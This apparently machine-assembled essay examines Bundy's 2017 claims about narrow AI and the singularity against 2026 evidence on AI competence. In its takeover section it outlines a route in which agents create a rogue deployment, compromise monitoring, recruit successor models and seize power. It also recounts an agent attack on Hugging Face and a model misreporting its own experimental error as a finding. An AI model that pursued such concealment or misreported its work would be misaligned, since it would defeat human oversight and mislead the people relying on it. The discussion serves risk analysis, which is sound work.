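# Are Machines Competent Enough to Take Over, and Does the Idea of a Singularity Make Sense?

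## Bundy's argument that dumb machines, not smart ones, are the danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. Some scientists have long worried that such machines could outgrow human control. A related term, the technological singularity, refers to several distinct ideas about a break in history caused by accelerating technology or by machines smarter than humans.

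The computer scientist Alan Bundy has worked at the University of Edinburgh since 1971, mostly on programs that prove mathematical theorems. In February 2017 he published *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a three-page opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It argues that AI endangers people by being too dumb rather than too smart, and that the concept of a singularity is ill conceived.

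### The warnings that prompted it

Bundy's piece was a reply to warnings from famous people. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that a machine able to match humans would redesign itself faster and faster, while humans could improve only at the pace of biological evolution. Two months earlier Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had told a symposium at MIT that intelligent machines could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. In March 2015 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered whether humans would end up as gods, family pets or ants underfoot, Quartz reported. By June he had got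 over the fear, Fortune (2015) reported, because he thought very smart machines would know they had to preserve nature, including humans.

The computer scientists Dietterich and Horvitz responded to the famous warnings about AI before Bundy did, in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). They wanted their colleagues to keep studying how people might lose control of AI, but urged them to concentrate on five nearer risks: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, muddled handovers between machine and human, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. Bundy saw an apparent paradox in their playing down the famous warnings yet listing threats of their own. He resolved it by observing that all the threats they listed come from AI being too dumb. The last one fits this explanation least well, since it concerns "increasingly competent automation", and Bundy deals with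 employment separately.

### The terms of the argument

A narrow AI system performs well on one kind of task, such as playing the board game Go, but cannot do others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. No such system existed in 2017. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

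An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own to pursue a task, using tools such as a computer or the internet. The word matters more now than it did to Bundy, who used it loosely for things like automated trading programs.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism, in which people build a machine smart enough to design a better one, that machine designs one better still, and each round makes the next easier. Hawking's remark about machines that redesign themselves is a version of this idea.

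Bundy writes of a "threat to humanity", which is broader than a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. For example, a computer that started a nuclear war by mistake would threaten humanity without gaining control over it.

### The first claim: smart machines are no present threat

Laid out as premises, the claim runs as follows.

1. AI systems are very good in very narrow areas and useless everywhere else.
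2. A smart machine could threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence.
3. General intelligence is not in sight.
4. So smart machines are no present threat to humanity.

To show that AI is narrow, Bundy points to four celebrated systems, among them IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, each helpless outside its specialty. In an exchange of letters with Bundy, the reader Myriam Abramson objected that four deliberately narrow programs could not represent the whole field, and that machine vision and speech recognition had already reached levels comparable to human performance. Abramson added that smart machines threaten humanity indirectly. Bundy replied that the systems were narrow not only by design but also because nobody had yet achieved AGI, "a goal that still looks distant". His premise is therefore about what researchers were able to build, and a counterexample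 would have to be a system with real breadth, not a more impressive specialized one.

Bundy's argument assumes that a threat would require general intelligence, though he never states this outright. Without that assumption, the narrowness of machines would have no bearing on how dangerous they are. He comes closest to stating it in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), which discusses a White House report of October 2016. There he describes the fear that machines with AGI will become smarter than people and take humanity's place as the dominant species. If smart machines can threaten humanity only in this way, then there is no such threat without AGI.

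Most of Bundy's evidence supports his forecast that general intelligence is not in sight. The computer scientist John McCarthy had advocated general intelligence at the field's founding conference in 1956, and Bundy, having lived through "too many AI hype cycles", saw no reason to expect the next sixty years' worth of progress to come any faster. He also pointed to commonsense reasoning, which researchers generally agreed a general system would need. A 2015 survey of the subject had found many problems still intractable. He did not think engineers could get around this difficulty by combining narrow systems in what he called the "Big Switch" approach, where a program passes each task to whichever system can handle it. Such a program would still lack the human ability to combine several kinds of thinking on one problem, which people do routinely.

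In the review, Bundy describes progress towards AGI as disappointing, with no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future, and calls narrow systems "idiot savants". Bundy thought the White House was wise to ignore the singularity, which its report had said was a long way off, if it happened at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, read the same report quite differently. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomes it as very promising because the report recommends investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges.

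Cost gives Bundy another reason to doubt that AGI will arrive. He borrows an analogy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. People now understand how birds fly and could build ever more faithful artificial birds, but the expense would keep climbing, and aeroplanes and helicopters already do the job. Bundy expects AI to develop the same way, into a "zoo" of different machines, each with as much intelligence as its task requires. He predicts that their areas of dumbness will shrink but not disappear, even after scientists understand human thought in depth. This is a much longer-range forecast than saying AGI is "not in sight", because even if a scientific breakthrough showed how to build AGI, people might still not have enough reason to pay for it.

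### Why dumb machines do harm

Bundy sees danger in people overestimating what machines can do. Someone who watches a program beat every human at Go assumes it has all-round ability, as a human who played that well would. Bundy's review explains that this inference comes naturally because, before AI, every intelligent creature people had met, human or animal, had some degree of general intelligence. People then rely on the machine for something outside its range, and it fails without warning. For example, a diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover.

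Bundy therefore argues that an AI system should have an internal model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when they exceed those limits. It should also be able to explain its reasoning in terms users can follow. Engineers need better methods for verifying such systems. Because AI systems are "increasingly self-improving", the warnings, explanations and checks have to adapt as the systems change.

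Bundy also claims that people's focus on a remote superhuman threat is obscuring a real subhuman one, but he offers no evidence that one concern draws attention away from the other. The press also conveyed his point poorly. Motherboard introduced the piece by saying that "crappy AI" was more likely "to be our downfall", whereas Bundy was mainly concerned about harm to individuals.

### What Bundy concedes

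Bundy thinks AGI is possible. He believes that science can explain all of human cognition, and that the ability to reproduce it artificially will "surely" follow. He therefore disagrees with Hawking and Musk about timing and about what people will find worthwhile to build.

Bundy makes a larger concession about dumb machines. In the abstract of his manuscript he says flatly that they threaten individual humans "but not ... humanity". In the body, however, he accepts that they could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let one launch weapons of mass destruction on its own. His example is Star Wars, the American missile-defence plan of 1983. The danger in such a case comes from the authority people have given the machine and has little to do with its intelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz had made much the same point about computers in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment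 for making biologically active molecules, writing that the system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

Bundy also lists mass automation of jobs as "another potential existential threat". For the foreseeable future, he expects humans to coordinate many narrow systems, notice when one faces a problem it can't handle, and deal with unusual cases themselves. He calls it an open question whether this will leave everyone with a living income and satisfying work. In the review he is more pessimistic and expects job losses to far exceed job creation at first, perhaps with a period of mass unemployment.

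### The second claim: the singularity is ill conceived

Bundy uses "singularity" for the point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He argues directly against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated Moore's Law to predict a singularity around 2045. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years.

1. The idea of a singularity assumes that intelligence is a single scale, rather like IQ, on which every animal species has a place and up which AI is climbing.
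2. It assumes that faster hardware moves machines up that scale.
3. Intelligence is not a single scale.
4. Faster hardware is not enough for progress in AI, which also needs new algorithms and new concepts.
5. So the concept of a singularity is ill conceived.

Bundy calls the point about the scale more crucial than the one about hardware. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, he pictures intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems occupy different points from any animal. If that is right, a machine could be far ahead of humans in some respects and far behind in others, and it would be unclear what "exceeds human intelligence" meant. The point about hardware is more modest. Bundy says that Moore's Law will not "inevitably" lead to a singularity, which leaves open that something else might.

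Dubhashi and Lappin's *AI Dangers* (2017), a companion piece in the same issue, develops the hardware point. Moore's Law describes chips, and physics will eventually put a stop to it. AI progresses in irregular and often unexpected spurts, so its growth can't be inferred from that of chips. Dubhashi and Lappin judge the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small", at least within the foreseeable future. However, they define a singularity differently from Bundy, as the point when machines correct their own defects and program themselves into superintelligent successors.

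That process is Good's intelligence explosion. Bundy mentions it as part of the history but doesn't argue against it separately. Dietterich and Horvitz do, writing that a runaway chain of self-redesign runs counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and the limits it places on learning and reasoning. They grant that nobody had formally explored the possibility, and that self-design could still bring "significant jumps in competencies".

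### Two claims, tested separately

Either claim could be true without the other. Even if intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will ever pass humans at a single identifiable moment, a machine could be poor at most things and still good enough at a few to do enormous damage. If instead the singularity is a clear concept that describes an event two centuries away, Bundy would be wrong about the concept but right that smart machines are no present threat.

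Both claims date from before large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and program. In *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023) noted that these models could carry out many open-ended language tasks, often close to human level on some measures. They did not return to the 2017 argument. By then the possibility of such models taking over the world had become "a major point of public discussion", as Baum (2024) wrote in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*.

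Different evidence bears on different premises of the first claim:

- The premise that AI is narrow, and the forecast that general intelligence is not in sight, depend on how broad the competence of present systems has become.
- The premise that a threat would need general intelligence depends on what a takeover would actually require. Some of the necessary abilities may be ones that machines already have.
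- Even if every premise held today, it would take a further step to get from "no threat yet" to "not worth worrying about yet". That step depends on how much warning people would get and how long they would need to prepare.

For the second claim:

- Whether the singularity assumes a single scale and ever-faster hardware depends on which of the several ideas called by that name is in question.
- The denial that intelligence is a single scale is partly a matter of measurement, of whether ability at one task goes along with ability at others, in people and in machines.
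- Bundy's point that hardware is not enough leaves room for machines that find the new algorithms themselves. Whether they could set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, and on how far AI is already speeding up AI research.

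## Narrow and general competence

Bundy's argument starts from the premise that AI is narrow. Whether that still holds in late 2026 depends on what counts as competence. A machine is competent at a kind of task if it can repeatedly do tasks of that kind to the required standard, including new ones. Nobody can observe competence directly. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as "constructs" that researchers infer from the measurements. For example, researchers might infer skill at chess from a win at chess, but inferring skill at strategy in general from the same win would be much bolder.

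"General" competence can mean at least three things:

- **Breadth:** the system can do many kinds of task.
- **Transfer:** it can do unfamiliar tasks, unlike those its developers trained it on.
- **Reliability:** it can carry long, messy work through to a usable result with nobody there to catch its mistakes.

In people these tend to go together, so we usually use one word for all of them. But a person can have one without the others. A student who has crammed for exams in twelve subjects has breadth, but may struggle in the first week of a job.

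### What one performance shows

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that people make bad predictions about AI partly because they confuse performance with competence. People constantly estimate what someone can do from a single thing they have seen that person do, and they are good at it. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, a visitor might also ask them how to pay on the bus. If a hardware store employee sends a customer looking for electrical fittings to the garden tools, the customer will ask someone else about bathroom fixtures.

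Brooks argues that this inference fails for machines. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people throw one, and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions at all. Bundy had already criticised people for drawing the same inference from a program's win at Go. Brooks adds that the inference works for people because they have familiar combinations of abilities, which machines may lack.

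The hardware-store example should worry sceptics too, although Brooks doesn't use it that way. People infer incompetence from a single failure just as readily as they infer competence from a success. If a machine has an unfamiliar combination of abilities, a silly mistake on one task is weak evidence about how well it can do others.

Brooks also blames words that pack many meanings together, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words." "Learn" is one, since learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning the tune of a song. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they picture a person learning it and everything else that person would gain in the process.

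Some of his illustrations are now out of date. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but language models now write software commercially. His distinction between performance and competence has held up much better, as tests of those models show.

### Bundy's four machines

Bundy's examples were all champions of something:

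- Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. (Bundy dates the win to 1996.) It could not even move the pieces on a physical board.
- Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 race for driverless vehicles, the DARPA Urban Challenge. It could only drive.
- Watson, another IBM system, beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.
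- AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It too needed a human to move the pieces.

Watson's competence was also narrow, because answering quiz questions is one kind of task even when the questions cover many subjects. According to Brooks, Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not transfer their skill to a version of their game with slightly different rules, though a good human player can.

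Bundy noted that the methods behind these machines could be applied to other tasks. IBM was developing versions of Watson for healthcare, publishing and a talking toy, and DeepMind used techniques like AlphaGo's to build programs for other board games. In each case, though, engineers had to produce another narrow system, so in 2017 the field had a general method for building narrow machines but no general machine.

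His "Big Switch" between narrow systems would have provided some breadth. A box containing Deep Blue, Boss, Watson and AlphaGo could play chess and Go, drive, and answer quiz questions. It could not do a job that combined these skills, nor could it do any other kind of task.

### Breadth

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model meant for almost any work that people do at a computer. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, do research online, analyse scientific data and build a website, then check that the site's features work. OpenAI adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The same trained system does all of this without engineers rebuilding it for each job.

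A company's list of what its product can do is partly advertising, but outside tests support the point about breadth. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into an index of overall capability, and calculates separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra is better in one field than the other, but it is strong in both, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

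Language models have begun to control robots. Anthropic found in 2026 that newer models are much better than older ones at changing their strategy and at turning what they see into suitable actions.

How well the models control a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect them to it. In Anthropic's tests, they mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot, and they still need such a controller for humanoids. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, notes that there are long delays between commands because the models think slowly and internet connections add to the wait. It also warns that this way of running a robot may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

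A language model that calls on a specialized controller looks a bit like the Big Switch, but Bundy imagined the switch as a simple dispatcher. The language model interprets the robot's camera images, chooses an action and changes its strategy if the action fails, which is a good part of the integration he found missing. He had expected humans to coordinate the narrow systems.

Whether so much breadth adds up to AGI depends on where one sets the bar.

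- Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by how many skilled humans they outperform across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI has to beat half of them and "expert" AGI 90%. As Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out, the comparison is with people who specialize in the task, because employers don't hire at random. The 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still put AI one level below competent.
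- Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He judged in November that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualified. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says himself, most actual jobs.
- OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, Latent Space reported.

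All of them are arguing about systems that are already broad. On breadth, Bundy's description of AI no longer fits.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

A sceptic could reply that breadth is easy for a system that has read almost everything. If nearly every task is familiar, a language model might just be an enormous collection of narrow skills. Testing this objection requires tasks the model could not have practised.

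One attempt, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. Astra scored 99.9%, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. The software vendor MindStudio reports two reasons for caution. Astra used a special adapter for the test, while the older models on OpenAI's comparison chart ran under less favourable conditions, so it is unclear how much Astra improved on them. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, also treats the result as a real step forward in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence.

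A test using a video game comes closer to Brooks's point about changing the rules. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires long chains of decisions and many accurate clicks. In the spring of 2026 the best models could barely finish it. By October they were winning more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the game is nearly ten years old and the models' training data included plenty about it, Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026.

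At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of runs in the original game and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra played the unfamiliar game better. Still, winning that often in the sequel makes it unlikely that the models relied only on remembered advice. Top human players win far more often than the models, an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel at those settings.

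Present models can apply what they have learned to unfamiliar tasks, which Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not, but in games they do this less well than the best people. These tests cover only unfamiliar situations that a player can deal with in one sitting. Much of what is unfamiliar in a job takes weeks to absorb, and a worker needs memory to do that.

### An attempt to measure AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to score AI systems against a human standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility is breadth and proficiency is how well the system does each thing. The systems it scored were weakest in memory. Gary Marcus, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the review of commonsense reasoning that Bundy relied on in 2017.

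To turn the definition into a score, they started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results correlate. They took ten broad abilities from the theory and adapted the kinds of test that psychologists give to people for each one. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would be AGI.

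| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

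The total doubled in about two years, with gains across most of the list. GPT-4 already had full marks for everyday common sense, tested with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. These simple questions cover only part of the commonsense reasoning that Bundy had treated as one of the main obstacles to general intelligence, but the programs Brooks described would have failed them completely. GPT-5's biggest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to transfer and is needed for problems that habit and stored knowledge can't solve alone.

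The scores for speed, retrieval (which includes recalling facts without making things up) and long-term memory storage did not change. The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking. Its tests measure whether a system can retain the gist of a story, repeat a sequence after a delay, or keep applying a user's correction later without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on all of them. Brooks's warning about the word "learn" applies here, because a model that learned a huge amount in training may learn nothing lasting from the people it then works with.

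Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, so a zero like this lowers a system's total by at most 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding treats abilities as if they could make up for one another, so an excellent score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. If one instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root (a geometric mean), a single zero would make the result zero, and both models would get zero. That seems too harsh on a system with GPT-5's range, but it shows how much the overall score depends on the way the ten scores are combined.

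In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. He observes that developers work around the gap by letting the model read a very long stretch of text at once or look things up in outside files. These workarounds can make a system useful for some jobs but not others, like an employee who keeps thorough notes but remembers nothing else.

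The measure also tests mathematics only up to the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so AI's later achievements in research mathematics cannot raise the total score. The measure excludes motor skills and specialized professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore be dangerous or very valuable while scoring well below 100%.

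Anyone can apply the tests by hand to a newer model, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a 2025 model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the state of AI at the end of 2026.

### Reliability on real work

Researchers often measure a model's reliability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. A more direct approach is to give the model somebody's job. In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own tasks over to the best AI agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the approach, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do, see how well AI does them, and keep checking. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

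Epoch then expanded the idea, and in October 2026 it published results for six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

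Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. They also say that if a person had handed in the same work, they would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

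The models were better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. Two of the failures give a sense of what went wrong:

- Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported this as a key finding about what those models could do, when it was a fault in its own set-up.
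- Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from. It still produced a chart crammed with too much information, where an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that again none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

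AI has scored much higher in mathematics. Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best models apart. The same model scored 65% in the October work test. These scores understate the gap, because FrontierMath counts only whole problems solved, while the 65% includes criteria partly met. If Epoch had marked the work tasks as pass or fail, Astra would have scored zero on them.

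Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at real work. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, they often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the test. Such training can't be the main reason in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that nobody had an answer to. Ease of grading looks more important. A FrontierMath problem is fully stated and has an answer that a computer can check, whereas a good part of the work in Epoch's tasks is deciding what the question is and noticing when something has gone wrong.

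Epoch's test also has weaknesses. It covers 11 tasks at one small research organization, which set the standard and did the grading. New employees normally get feedback on a first draft, but the models got none. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, the test will keep showing failure however good the models become.

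The Remote Labor Index, a much wider test, gives a similar result. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index launched, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about double the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. That is fast progress, but Claude Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on more than four projects out of five.

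### Uneven ability and misplaced trust

Bundy was right that the machines of 2017 had narrow expertise that was "non-existent elsewhere", but this is no longer true of all machines. A single model can now write software, help to solve open problems in mathematics and win a video game that came out the same year. Companies have also found it worthwhile to build one general model and sell it for everything, rather than the "zoo" of separate machines that Bundy pictured. Specialized systems such as robot controllers remain as tools that the general model can use.

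His weaker forecast, that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing, has held up well so far. The shrinking is easy to see in Epoch's abandoned chart task and in the progress on freelance work. Two years of rapid improvement are too little evidence to tell whether some dumbness will always remain.

Bundy's worry about trust has held up better than the rest of his argument. Just as people could be overawed by a win at Go, someone today might see a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath and assume that the model can run a simple experiment unsupervised. This mistake is harder to catch than the old one, because Deep Blue could not have written a research report at all, while Astra produced a finished report with a false finding in it. Mollick notes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder for users to spot.

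An AI system that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery, or prefers its own work to better work, doesn't yet understand its limits in the way Bundy asked for.

A defender of Bundy can still say that AI lacks general competence if "general" includes reliability, but that is a much weaker premise than Bundy's. It was obvious that machines that could each do only one thing couldn't threaten humanity through their intelligence. Machines can now do a great many things unreliably, so whether they could be a threat depends on how much reliability that would take.

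## What a machine takeover would be and what it would need

A machine takeover would mean that AI systems gained lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Nobody would have to die. A machine regime that kept everyone fed and comfortable would still count if people didn't want it and could never vote it out or switch it off. An accidental nuclear war would not count, because the human survivors would still be in charge.

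The definition therefore leaves out several of the worst things AI could do, including the ones Bundy took most seriously.

### Accidents

Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued against the Strategic Defense Initiative (Star Wars). Satellites would spot a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. All this had to happen within seconds, so no human could check the alarm first. Bundy and his colleagues thought the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the war the plan was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already triggered missile warning systems, though a human could still call off the response. British defence scientists working on the plan admitted they agreed when a group from Edinburgh put the argument to them.

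A human check of this kind mattered in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and concluded that it was a false alarm. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez what an AI would have done in Petrov's place.

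If the moon had set off the Star Wars missile defence system, a huge number of people might have died, but the system would have gained nothing, because it had no aim that a war would serve and no way to act afterwards.

Bundy's other example is the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Fast automated trading programs added to the fall. This is slightly closer to a takeover, because people had already handed decisions to machines that acted faster than anyone could follow. But each program followed its own trading rules and competed with the others rather than working with them, and the programs' owners could switch them off.

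### Misuse and gradual loss of control

People could also use obedient machines to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could become easier. Leaders could replace human staff with an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus sees a roughly 23% chance that control of the future will fall to a group of under 25 people. The figure is largely a gut feeling, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend.

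In a coup like that, people would hold the power even if machines did all of the planning and fighting. A reasonable test is whether anybody could still order the machines to stop and have them obey. Outsiders might struggle to apply this test, because an AI system secretly loyal to its developer could look to a government exactly like one pursuing its own goal. A machine good enough to run a coup for somebody also has nearly all the abilities it would need to run one for itself, though it lacks the goal of doing so.

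Power could also pass to machines without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests mainly because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, that need goes away. A company that refuses to replace its workers with machines loses to one that replaces them. Laws might hold this back, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever sought power.

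The outcome would be much like a takeover, and many people would surely call it one. But it requires far less of the machines, which need only be competitive at enough jobs. They don't need a goal of ruling or a plan, and they don't need to hide anything. Bundy's worry about mass automation fits this outcome better than it fits the accidents he describes.

### What the machines would need

A deliberate takeover would need all of the following:

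- A goal that control would serve. The machines would not have to want power for its own sake. Any ambitious aim that people would interrupt if they could would give the machines a reason to stop them.
- Planning, over weeks or years, with the ability to change the plan when something goes wrong.
- Concealment, for as long as people could still end the attempt easily.
- Resources such as computing power, money and access to other people's systems.
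- Physical force, or enough people willing to supply it.
- The ability to survive the human response, which could include cutting power to data centres, restoring old software, and war.

None of the machines on Bundy's list of champions had even one of these. A current language model might have several to some degree, so the reliability problem from Epoch AI's work tests matters. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish all hundred about 90% of the time.

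How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. Agents trying to break into computers can fail thousands of times with little consequence if nobody traces the attempts. Concealment leaves much less room for error, because one discovery may lead people to look for everything else. A machine could therefore be sloppy at most of the work, but it would have to be extremely dependable at hiding it. It could make more mistakes if its overseers were careless.

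### The route through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has described a route on which the machines need no physical force until the end. She set it out after helping to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In outline, the route in Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, goes like this:

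1. Agents working inside an AI company establish a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that might reveal it.
3. The company goes on training more capable models. The agents draw these into the group and try to make sure that the newcomers share its aims.
4. The company delegates more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
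5. By then governments and militaries depend on the company's systems, and the group can use that dependence to seize power by force.

On this route, the company itself meets many of the requirements. It pays for the computing power, builds the better successors, and hands over authority because doing so is profitable, so the agents mostly need to stay hidden and be useful.

The third step, getting a more capable model to share the agents' aims, looks hard because the agents would have to solve a version of the problem that their own developers had failed to solve with them. The new model might have different aims, or might report the agents. But the agents would be close to the training process and might be able to interfere with it directly.

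The last step depends on how far governments come to rely on AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that they would need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If AI can find flaws in important software, defenders need AI to patch them fast enough. If intelligent drones can hunt down anyone, a government may need its own drones to stop them. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. The American and Chinese systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different goals. This happens in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

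### Three ways to get an army

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who studies military AI, takes rogue agents seriously but doubts that they would take over. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) says that AI would have to want a takeover, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and face people careless enough to give it that power. It would then have to take existing weapons, build its own, get soldiers not to fight, or combine these approaches.

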